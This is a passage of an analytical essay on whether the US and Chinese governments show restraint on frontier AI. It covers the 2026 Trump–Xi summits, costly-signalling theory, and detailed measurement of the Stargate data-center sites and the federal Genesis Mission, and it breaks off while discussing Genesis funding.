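# National compute buildouts and state AI missions as evidence against restraint

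## What restraint means here and what makes a signal costly

A national compute buildout is the construction of data centers, with their chips and power supply, on the scale of a whole country. A state AI mission is a programme that a government launches and directs under its own name. In 2026 the United States and China were pursuing both, while their presidents met three times and discussed the risks of AI each time.

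Both governments talk about the risks of AI while building more compute, which seems inconsistent. If either were willing to hold back the most powerful systems, the other would have good reason to want to know, since an agreement to slow down is only worth signing with a partner who might keep it. Statements of concern are weak evidence of that willingness because they are easy to make. Spending seems to be stronger evidence of a government's intentions, and it may show that neither government means what it says about risk. That depends on what counts as holding back, and on whether a government willing to hold back would have spent any differently.

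### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026

The May meeting in Beijing produced no signed text on AI, The Next Web reported at the time. On the flight out, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which kind, he said they were the standard ones "that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

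Xi's state visit to Washington in September went further. The White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. Researchers usually keep the term for systems far beyond human ability, so readers may take the dialogue's title to mean more than it does. The Chinese government also announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as lacking major breakthroughs.

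Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the US-China incident channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had earlier proposed something slightly more definite, an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

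Trump's own remarks were consistent with this. On the morning of the summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that, at the launch of a government website, he also said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies.

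Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump told the broadcaster NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) carried the account of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi asks for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and Trump names super intelligence as an area for cooperation. It doesn't mention agreed guardrails, so Trump's word is the only evidence here for them. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) is probably the fairest short description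 of where the two men stood that day.

A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more concrete result in an interview. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

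The compute buildout continued throughout. According to The Next Web, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Apple planned to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers. In the same interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

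### Restraint in building and restraint in use

Bessent also said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he seems clearly right. Two governments can agree that a human must approve every major strike and still train the largest models they can afford. They have accepted restraint in use, which limits what they do with AI once they have it.

In what follows, restraint without that qualifier has a narrower meaning: a government's choice not to build, or to slow, frontier AI that it could otherwise have had. The best-developed recent work on the subject, Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), uses the word differently. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it came to possess AI strong enough to threaten their survival, and by restraint they mean a decision not to make that threat even when it would be easy. They mention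 the option of never developing superintelligence but place it outside their scope. Because they assume the United States has already built the system, their conclusions don't apply to the question of whether to build it, though their account of how governments make promises believable still does.

The definition covers only a government's choices, so it excludes those of companies. A laboratory that delays a model out of caution shows restraint, but the delay is little evidence of restraint by the US or Chinese government unless that government was involved in it.

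The phrase "could otherwise have had" excludes inability. If a Chinese laboratory trains a smaller model because US export rules keep it from getting the best chips, China has not shown restraint. Neither has the United States, since its rules slow a rival's AI and leave its own alone. A government can have several motives for passing up computing power it could have bought, and the motive determines whether it is showing restraint. Bessent said in his interview that China was placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. On that account, China was choosing between suppliers rather than showing restraint.

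A frontier project is an effort to train or house AI systems at least as capable as the strongest that exist at the time. That standard rises, so a data center that would have been a frontier project in 2024 may be an ordinary one two years later, and a government that cancels an ordinary one has not given up a frontier project. A forgone project is a frontier project that a government could have carried out or allowed but chose not to, and it would be the clearest possible evidence of restraint.

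### Chips, power and the gigawatt

Frontier AI requires buildings full of chips. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each pass, which can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. They also need chips to run the trained model, because every answer takes computation. People in the field call this computation, and loosely the hardware that performs it, "compute".

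AI developers need both chips and electricity to train and run models, so a shortage of either delays their work. A government that wanted to hold back could therefore refuse permits for power or limit who may buy and assemble the chips.

Analysts usually measure a site's size by the power it can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 watts with its share of the server, networking and cooling. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run around 700,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the same site filled with them can match more than a million H100s. Because gigawatts alone can mislead, analysts also count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

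Both measures are limited because the same data center can train the world's most powerful model one month and run an older model to answer routine questions the next. From outside, a buildout shows that a country will be able to do frontier work at a certain scale, but not how much of that capacity will go to frontier work.

### Cheap talk and the four kinds of cost

Cheap talk is a statement that the sender gives up nothing by making. It may well be true, but a rival cannot tell from it whether a government means to hold back or to race, because either kind of government can say that AI must stay under human control.

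A costly signal avoids this problem. It is an act that a sender with other intentions would be less willing to take because of its cost, so a rival can learn something about the sender's intentions from it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces the idea to economics, where Michael Spence in the 1970s analysed seller actions whose cost depends on product quality. Only sellers of good products can afford these actions, so buyers can use them to tell good sellers from bad. James Fearon brought the idea into the study of international relations in 1997 and distinguished two ways a state's signal can be costly, while Quek argues that there are four.

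Quek classifies any cost by whether the sender incurs it now or later, and by whether its amount depends on the sender keeping its word. This gives four types of cost, of which Fearon had named only two.

A state pays sunk costs when it sends the signal and cannot recover them. Quek's example is the United States building a nuclear base in an ally's territory to show that it will defend the ally. Installment costs, such as guarding and staffing that base each year, come later but must be paid whatever happens. They can easily be the larger part of the total. Quek cites a total of $384 million for building special nuclear storage at existing allied airbases, and estimates that maintaining a single NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year.

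With tied hands, the sender loses something only if it breaks its word. The standard case is a leader's public promise, which voters or allies will punish the leader for breaking. With reducible costs, the sender pays at the start and can recover the money by doing what it promised. The simplest version would be a deposit that a third party returns only if the government keeps to an agreed limit.

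CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, has applied Quek's four categories to AI. The table lists each category with one of CSET's examples.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the bill? | Example in AI, from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the signal | No | Building large facilities to test and evaluate AI |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
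| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Reducible | At the time of the signal | Yes: it can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Real acts tend to mix these kinds of cost. Mobilising an army is the textbook sunk cost, but it also improves the state's chances in a war and exposes its leaders to embarrassment if they then back down, so Quek treats it as a mixed case. In Quek's experiments on what people find credible, low sunk, installment and tied-hands costs did no better than costless statements, and credibility rose sharply only when these costs were high. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. These experiments tested perceptions under controlled conditions, which differ from those of a summit, but they give reason to be wary of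 treating a small gesture as even weak evidence.

The agreements of September and November look like weak signals by this standard. Trump's remark about minimum guardrails could in principle bind him, since he made it in public. But he says the content of that promise was never defined, so others could not recognise a breach and punish it. The incident channel will cost something to set up and staff, but a government set on racing would want one too, because it also has reason to fear an accident or a misread attack. The channel is therefore good news about crisis management but almost no evidence of willingness to build less.

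### Why a large expense is not yet a signal

An act's cost does not by itself determine what the act signals, though the discussion so far may have suggested that it does. This is true even of a buildout worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a small example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a government is of one of two kinds, cautious or racing, and its rival can't see which. Suppose too that persuading the rival of its caution is worth 25 to either kind, in whatever unit one likes. Now take an act that costs a cautious government 10 and a racing government 40. The cautious government will do it, the racing one won't, and the rival who sees it done knows which government it faces. If instead the act costs 10 to both, both will do it and the rival learns nothing. If it costs 40 to both, neither will bother. In general the act separates the two only when

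cost to the cautious government < value of persuading the rival < cost to the racing government.

The cost of an action matters only relative to the value of persuading others. An action is a signal about restraint if it would cost a government that intends restraint a different amount than one that does not. If both kinds of government would pay a trillion dollars for the same action, taking it gives no evidence of which kind a government is.

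The example may understate how costly a signal must be, because it assumes that persuasion is worth the same to both kinds of government. A racing government might gain more from it, since a rival who relaxes is easier to outrun. Patell and Guest worry for a similar reason that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it no longer needed to.

A pure sunk cost is money the sender spends without getting anything back, but a company or state that spends $10 billion on a data center can then rent it out, run public services on it or use it for weapons research. The cost that matters for signalling is what remains after those returns. For a profitable site that could be nothing, and the site would be worth building even if nobody meant it as a signal.

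A buildout's size alone does not show hostile intent, because a cautious government might have wanted the same buildings for the same returns. Likewise, a big safety budget is not evidence of restraint if a racing government would have funded the same laboratories to make its products work. Giving up a frontier project looks like a more promising signal, because the loss should be greater for a government that cares more about being ahead.

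CSET defines costly signals more loosely, as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down or fails to deliver. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, and it leaves out the comparison with a different kind of sender. CSET also usefully warns that not all signals are intentional. A government may convey something to its rival by approving a power line for reasons unrelated to foreign policy.

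### Four stages of a programme, and who stands behind it

News reports tend to describe a large AI programme with a single number, which may refer to anything from a hoped-for project to working hardware. There are four stages to distinguish. A programme, or part of one, is announced when someone with authority over it says it will happen. It is committed when a contract or an appropriation (a legislature's grant of public money) binds someone to pay for it. It is under construction when site work has started, and running when its chips are drawing power and doing computation.

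The stages correspond to different kinds of cost. In Quek's nuclear base example, the United States takes on a future cost when it announces the base and a sunk cost when it builds it. Quek also separates future costs that a state cannot escape, for instance because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it, from those it might later decline to pay. A contract with a cheap exit clause creates the second kind. The Next Web says that the companies have "committed" the $650 billion for 2026, but that figure covers a whole year's spending and was compiled from first-quarter numbers, so it probably combines signed contracts with plans that managers could still cut.

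The difference between an announced project and a running one matters for judging restraint as well as for accounting. A government that quietly lets an announced project lapse may have given up very little if nobody was going to fund it, whereas one that shuts down a site where chips are already running gives up computing capacity it demonstrably had.

Compute programmes often differ in who pays and who decides. Private companies finance Stargate, the American data-center venture that Trump announced at the White House in 2025, whereas the Genesis Mission is a federal programme under the Department of Energy. Other arrangements are mixed. In some, a company pays and a government supplies land, permits or a guaranteed customer, while in others a state fund pays and a company picks the site. Only the parts that a government pays for or decides can be strong evidence of its intentions. Purely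 private projects are weaker evidence because they show only that the government did not stop them, which it perhaps could have done. Permitting a project costs a government far less than paying for it, and a government may permit many projects through inattention or because it lacks the legal power to stop them.

A rival may not distinguish clearly between state and private AI development. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it. They also point out that the US government buys AI from private firms for military use, through awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Beijing might therefore see commercial AI development as a national effort. That perception makes private spending more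 alarming to a rival than it should be. It also makes restraint harder to show, because a government that held back its own programmes while its companies kept building would have trouble persuading anyone that it had held back.

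## Measuring Stargate from announcement to running chips

Stargate is a plan to build very large data centers across the United States for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's main partners are Oracle, a cloud company that owns the chips at most of the sites, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Because Trump launched Stargate at the White House, it is the private buildout that a foreign government could most easily mistake for American state policy.

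People usually describe Stargate by the $500 billion target set at its launch. By November 2026, the running chips and the buildings that house them had cost an estimated $31 billion. Developers have spent more than that on unfinished sites, but total spending is still far below $500 billion.

### The launch and the contracts that followed

Trump announced Stargate in January 2025 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, beside him. He called it "the largest AI infrastructure project by far in history" and promised his administration would support it with "unprecedented speed and urgency", according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The partners aimed to build 10 GW of capacity for $500 billion.

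Private companies had begun the project under the previous president, before the White House launch gave it a national name. Builders began clearing land for the first site, in Abilene, Texas, at the end of May 2024, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a running estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That summer, Crusoe, the company developing the site, applied to Texas for permission to build a 360-megawatt gas plant there and received an answer in six days.

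The joint venture that Trump announced did very little for months. Oracle's Larry Ellison admitted in March 2025 that he had not yet signed any contracts. Heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, reported that the venture still had none more than half a year after the launch and planned only one small data center by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Oracle and OpenAI were building quickly at Abilene, outside the venture and without SoftBank, but OpenAI still called it a Stargate site. Stargate's progress by mid-2025 therefore depends on whether the name refers to the venture, which reportedly had no contracts, or to the sites, where the first two buildings were nearly ready. The name now usually refers to the sites.

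In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to the first very large contract, worth more than $300 billion over five years, to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity. In September the partners announced five more sites, three with Oracle and two with SoftBank. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, put the planned total at nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years.

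Much of that $400 billion had been announced but not fully committed. The planned capacity was "up to" 4.5 GW, so it could end up being less. The chipmaker Nvidia had pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI the day before, but under a letter of intent, which usually doesn't oblige anyone to pay. Altman said that OpenAI would spread the cost of its chips over the years in which customers used them. This is a sensible way to finance hardware, but it makes part of the plan depend on revenue that OpenAI does not have yet.

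Goldman also reported that the partners had promised to reach the full 10 GW and $500 billion by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule. They can only have meant arranging sites and contracts. At the end of the year, two buildings at Abilene were running, drawing about 0.3 GW together.

### Seven sites, one of them running

By April 2026, Stargate had seven American sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). If the partners finish them all, the sites will hold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, as much AI computing power as existed worldwide at the end of 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for each site.

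| Site | Planned power (GW) | Latest stage | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Running; last two buildings estimated | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Under construction | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Under construction | Late 2028 |
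| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Under construction | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared | Unknown |

The second site in the table is about two years behind the first. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the first of ten buildings will start operating in August 2027, six months after the completion date in a Texas state filing, and the last in November 2028. The estimate for Milam is less certain. Large sites have typically taken two to two and a half years from land clearing to reach 1 GW, which suggests Milam would reach it at the start of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* instead estimates the end of that year because delays are more common than early finishes.

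OpenAI has since added two projects larger than any of the seven. In July 2026 it announced a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, for which it was contracting 3.2 GW of power, to be delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. A month later it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Together they more than double the planned capacity, but neither will supply computing power for some time.

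### Why the Abilene estimate fell by half

Data centers are hard to measure partly because companies report their power in two ways. IT power is what reaches the chips and other computing equipment. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and everything else on the site. When complete, Abilene will have 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 1,200 MW of total facility power, so one accurate report of its size can be almost 50% higher than another.

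Analysts can estimate either figure from outside because chips produce so much heat. Satellites can photograph the outdoor cooling machines that remove it, and the number and type of these machines indicate how much power the chips could use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how its researchers combine such images with permit documents and hardware specifications.

The method is good at showing what a site could run, but less good at showing whether it is running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Abilene was running at 0.6 GW. A satellite image from late March had shown four of the eight buildings apparently finished, and the fourth building's completion date, given in a regulatory filing, had already passed. At roughly 0.15 GW of total power each, the four buildings add up to 0.6 GW.

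On 22 April, Oracle wrote in a post that 200 MW was operational at Abilene. That is the IT power of two buildings, which corresponds to about 0.3 GW of total power. Epoch AI halved its estimate and corrected the report the next day. It expected the third and fourth buildings to be running in late May, and its *Changelog* also moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November. The March image had shown fewer cars beside the third and fourth buildings than beside the first two, which in hindsight was a clue that they were not yet running.

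Even the corrected date may have been early. According to Cleanview, Crusoe indicated in June that the third and fourth buildings were still not online. The next firm evidence came on 10 September, when Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six buildings to its customer, with 618 MW and 75% of the campus's capacity.

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from 1 November, is 824 MW of IT power, about a million H100-equivalents and $31.2 billion. This assumes that the last two buildings are now running. Epoch's newest satellite image is from July, when workers were still fitting them out, and Oracle gave no date for them in September. Epoch inferred the November date from how long the third building had taken to reach the same state. That is reasonable, but similar reasoning proved premature in April. The confirmed figure is about 0.9 GW in total, and the full 1.2 GW is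 an estimate.

Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, a less publicized competitor, had passed 1 GW before this, in March 2026, according to Cleanview's analysis of satellite images. It used power from the ordinary grid.

### What Washington supplied

The federal government's clearest contribution to Stargate was publicity. The partners got a White House launch and a public promise of help, and they presented the plan as a partnership with the administration that would get projects past regulatory obstacles. When they showed journalists around Abilene in September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz told the audience that "America will beat China in the race for AI".

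At the launch, Trump endorsed the developers' existing plan to generate their own electricity at the data centers, which avoids a wait for a grid connection that can last years. Stargate's developers are now building 6.8 GW of their own generation, according to Cleanview. States issue most of the permits for it. Texas approved the first Abilene plant, and in November 2026 it allowed 620 gas engines with 2.6 GW of capacity for Shackelford County (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Power Plant*). Federal regulators matter mainly where a site needs a new gas pipeline, and in New Mexico they have slowed the project.

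The first site is on a private campus, so the federal government did not supply the land. It may be supplying the land for the 10 GW campus in Ohio, because that campus is named PORTS-Pike, and PORTS is the Energy Department's abbreviation for its former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County.

It is harder to establish whether any federal money has gone into Stargate. Goldman, Epoch AI and Cleanview all describe its finances without mentioning a federal grant, loan or guarantee. That makes a large direct subsidy unlikely, though it doesn't rule out federal tax breaks or aid to a supplier. The public support Goldman mentions is local tax abatements, which residents fear will run to billions of dollars. The federal government buys its own supercomputers under the Genesis Mission, but these are not part of Stargate.

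Companies supplied nearly everything else. Oracle is to own the chips at five of the seven sites and SoftBank at the other two. Specialist developers such as Crusoe and Vantage construct the buildings, and OpenAI pays to use them. Lenders and shareholders finance these companies and can slow construction if they become nervous. In October 2026, shares in CoreWeave, a company that runs AI data centers, fell by 23.6% in a week, and SB Energy put off selling shares to the public.

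The administration actively supported Stargate but did not pay for it. A rival can fairly conclude that Trump wanted the project to succeed, but the $500 billion is almost no evidence of how much he would have spent on it, because he did not control that money.

### Delays in Georgia and New Mexico

Two of OpenAI's projects ran into trouble with state authorities during 2026, to very different degrees.

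On 13 August, Georgia Power postponed the start of its 25-year contract to supply the Effingham County campus after state regulators signalled that they would object to its terms (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). The campus would use about three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta. The postponement gave the utility 12 days to satisfy the regulators and avoided a formal objection, which would have delayed the contract by 30 days. The regulator's staff then approved the contract with new protections for other customers and some transparency requirements (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*). The first power is due in 2028, so a delay of less than two weeks probably won't affect when the chips start running.

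The New Mexico site, known as Project Jupiter, has a much more serious problem. Oracle plans to power it with fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. The fuel cells need a gas pipeline about 27 kilometres long, whose connection point is on state land. New Mexico has twice refused access to that land, most recently on 14 July, a month before the pipeline was supposed to open.

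ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian article based on an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes four attempts to get around this:

- The pipeline company, Transwestern, applied for fast-track approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The commission raised objections, which leaves a full review of 18 to 24 months.
- Transwestern looked into an exemption from federal review for certain pipelines within one state, and conceded that the project did not qualify.
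- It proposed going around the state's land, but a landowner on the alternative route refused permission.
- Trucks could bring liquefied gas in the meantime. They could support 200 MW at most, and every 100 MW would take about 55 tanker loads a day.

SemiAnalysis expected a delay of one to two years. In August, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reported a shorter one, with the pipeline slipping to February 2027. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September Oracle sent the site's developer a notice of force majeure, a contract term for events outside a party's control, because of the energy delays. Oracle still says it is keeping to its planned start. Work on the site continued in October even as another permit proceeding was delayed (Searchlight New Mexico, *Oracle touts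 Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, 2026). Stargate may therefore have finished buildings in New Mexico without the power to run most of them.

### The national count

These projects are part of a larger pattern. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that at least 47 large American data-center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused that year. The count covers only the larger projects, so the true number is probably higher. A Korean summary, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), gives the main causes as power shortages, slow permits and the burden of financing. Analysts thought only about 35% of the planned pipeline had a realistic prospect of completion, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026).

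Other counts cover only projects that faced local opposition. Data Center Watch found that opponents had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports at least $260 billion in cancellations during 2026 that local opposition "accompanied", a word that leaves open whether the opposition caused them. Adding these totals together would be misleading because they overlap, and because some include projects that will open a few months late while others include only cancelled projects.

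### OpenAI's review after the November elections

Local opposition to data centers became more important on 3 November, when candidates who favoured pauses or stricter conditions for them won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, three states where OpenAI has large projects. The next day, OpenAI's executives began discussing whether to revise the computing capacity they expected for 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The story relied on one person familiar with the talks, and OpenAI had not decided to cut, postpone or cancel anything. Opponents mostly complained about electricity use, household bills and water.

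By the end of that week OpenAI was playing down any retreat. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the company had to "keep investing to meet customer demand", according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). OpenAI also promised to pay the full energy and infrastructure costs of future campuses it owns and runs, and to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials in discussions about new sites.

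The new officials could still slow it considerably. From January, Democrats will hold three of the five seats on Georgia's utility regulator, according to Grist's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026). In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on pausing all data-center permits until new rules are in place. But in mid-November the state ended a two-month pause on approving gas plants for data centers, and within a week it approved about 5 GW, including the plant for Shackelford County. EconoTimes judges that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing and that those due in 2028 or later face more risk. If that's right, the elections threaten the Georgia campus and the later Texas buildings more than anything OpenAI expected to use next year.

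### Counting announcements as spending

Stargate's $500 billion is an announced total, and the most common mistake is to treat it as money already spent. Epoch AI's figure of $31.2 billion for Abilene is about 6% of that total. Counting only the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed gives $23.4 billion, a little under 5%. Both figures leave out what developers have already paid for steel, land and engines at the unfinished sites. That sum could well be large, but it would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for $500 billion to be a fair description of spending by late 2026.

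Adding up the announcements counts some of the same spending more than once. The $500 billion target, Oracle's $300 billion agreement and Nvidia's $100 billion pledge come to $900 billion, but the Oracle agreement is part of carrying out the target, and Nvidia's money would presumably have helped pay for chips in the same buildings.

The announced sums may also cover more than construction. At $500 billion for 10 GW, Stargate would cost $50 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene works out to about $26 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Some of the gap may arise because the companies' numbers include years of rent, electricity or replacement chips, or because Epoch AI leaves out costs such as the on-site power plants. Comparing an announced sum with another country's construction budget requires knowing what the sum covers.

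A total for all American data-center spending in 2026 is hard to find. The nearest figure is The Next Web's total of more than $650 billion for five big technology companies, which includes spending abroad and leaves out Oracle, SoftBank and OpenAI. The estimated value of Stargate's Abilene site rose by about $23 billion between the end of 2025 and November 2026, equal to less than 4% of that total. If the partners had spent Stargate's announced $500 billion evenly over four years, the amount for 2026 would have been $125 billion, or 19%. Measuring Stargate by its announcement instead of the running site therefore makes it look more than five times as large as it was that year.

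Stargate's share is larger when measured by power. Currence, an energy research firm, tracks 777 announced projects of more than 50 MW, apparently most of them American. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that developers had announced about 190 GW since 2024 and scheduled about 16 GW to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW of that 16 GW was under construction by July. If its last two buildings are running, Abilene added roughly 0.9 GW in 2026, which would be nearly a fifth of the 5 GW, but the seven Stargate sites together are only about 5% of the 190 GW.

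### Reading a delay as restraint

It would be the opposite mistake to conclude that the United States is holding back because much of this capacity is late. According to Currence's figures, about 11 GW of the 16 GW due in 2026 showed no visible construction in July, roughly nine times Abilene's capacity. An observer in Beijing who counted all of that as restraint would think the United States had given up two thirds of a year's growth.

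But a delay shows restraint only if a government caused it in order to slow frontier AI. In Georgia, state regulators wanted better terms for other electricity customers and approved the contract once they had them. The New Mexico site is late because a company could not get a pipeline across state land. Many of the 47 projects in the Financial Times count stalled because developers lacked electricity, permits or money. None of these cases shows any sign that the federal government was trying to slow frontier AI.

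The closest thing to government restraint was in New Mexico, where the federal pipeline regulator took a step that slowed a frontier project. But the regulator was deciding how thoroughly to review a gas pipeline, and it would have faced the same decision if the customer had been a steelworks. Nothing suggests that the administration wanted the delay.

State moratoriums are a more awkward case, because the officials who impose them do intend to stop data centers. A pause in Texas would be a government's choice, and it could slow frontier AI more than any federal policy so far. But the officials would be acting for local reasons, and a state cannot commit the rest of the country. Beijing would therefore have no more reason to trust Washington, even though it would face somewhat less American computing power.

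A cancellation may not reduce the country's computing power. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, but dropped the plan in March 2026 and directed that capacity to other sites. Microsoft then made its own agreement with Crusoe for the 900 MW site next door. A list of cancelled projects would still show the dropped expansion as 0.9 GW that America chose not to build.

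## Measuring the Genesis Mission against its Manhattan Project comparison

The Genesis Mission is the US government's own AI programme, so it should be better evidence of the government's intentions than Stargate, which private companies pay for. It applies AI to scientific research, using the Department of Energy's supercomputers and data. The department runs 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Trump created the mission on 24 November 2025 by an executive order in which he compared it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

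The Manhattan Project cost about $10 billion a year in today's money. A Senate draft would give the Genesis Mission less than $0.5 billion for 2027, and the mission's projects mostly apply AI to particular scientific problems. Judging by its funding, the mission is a science programme of ordinary size, and the race to build the strongest AI is happening elsewhere.

### What Trump ordered

Trump told the Department of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) says the platform will combine the department's laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud computing with federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers are to use it to train scientific foundation models, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field such as chemistry. They will also build AI agents, programs that carry out a series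 of steps on their own, to test hypotheses and automate parts of the work.

The order gave the Secretary of Energy a series of deadlines:

- Within 60 days, list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.
- Within 90 days, identify the computing resources available, including those of companies.
- Within 120 days, choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more.
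- Within 240 days, review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI.
- Within 270 days, or by 21 August 2026, try to show the platform working on at least one of the challenges.

The department seems to have come close to the last of these. In July it promised its first award winners access to the platform. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* describes the launch of the American Science Cloud around the same time, which connects models, data and computers across the laboratories.

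The order's opening is much more dramatic than its instructions. Trump wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and that the challenges required an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported the next day that members of the administration had gone further and compared the two programmes in scale. The order contains no provision for slowing or limiting AI, and the risks it mentions concern the security of data and computers.

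The Genesis Mission order also contains no dollar figure. A president can tell a department what to do, but only Congress can grant the money. The phrase "subject to available appropriations", or a close variant, appears seven times in the order.

### New money and relabelled money

The sums officials have attached to the mission range from $150 million to $5 billion. They are at different stages, and most consist of money the government already had for research.

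The smallest sum, $150 million, is the clearest case of new public money. Congress appropriated it in its 2025 budget law, months before the order, for AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025), a page on a partisan site.

The department invited applications for $293 million in research awards and in July 2026 selected 278 projects, 168 led by universities and 87 by national laboratories. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to deliver nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection only opened negotiations, and the department kept the right to withdraw.

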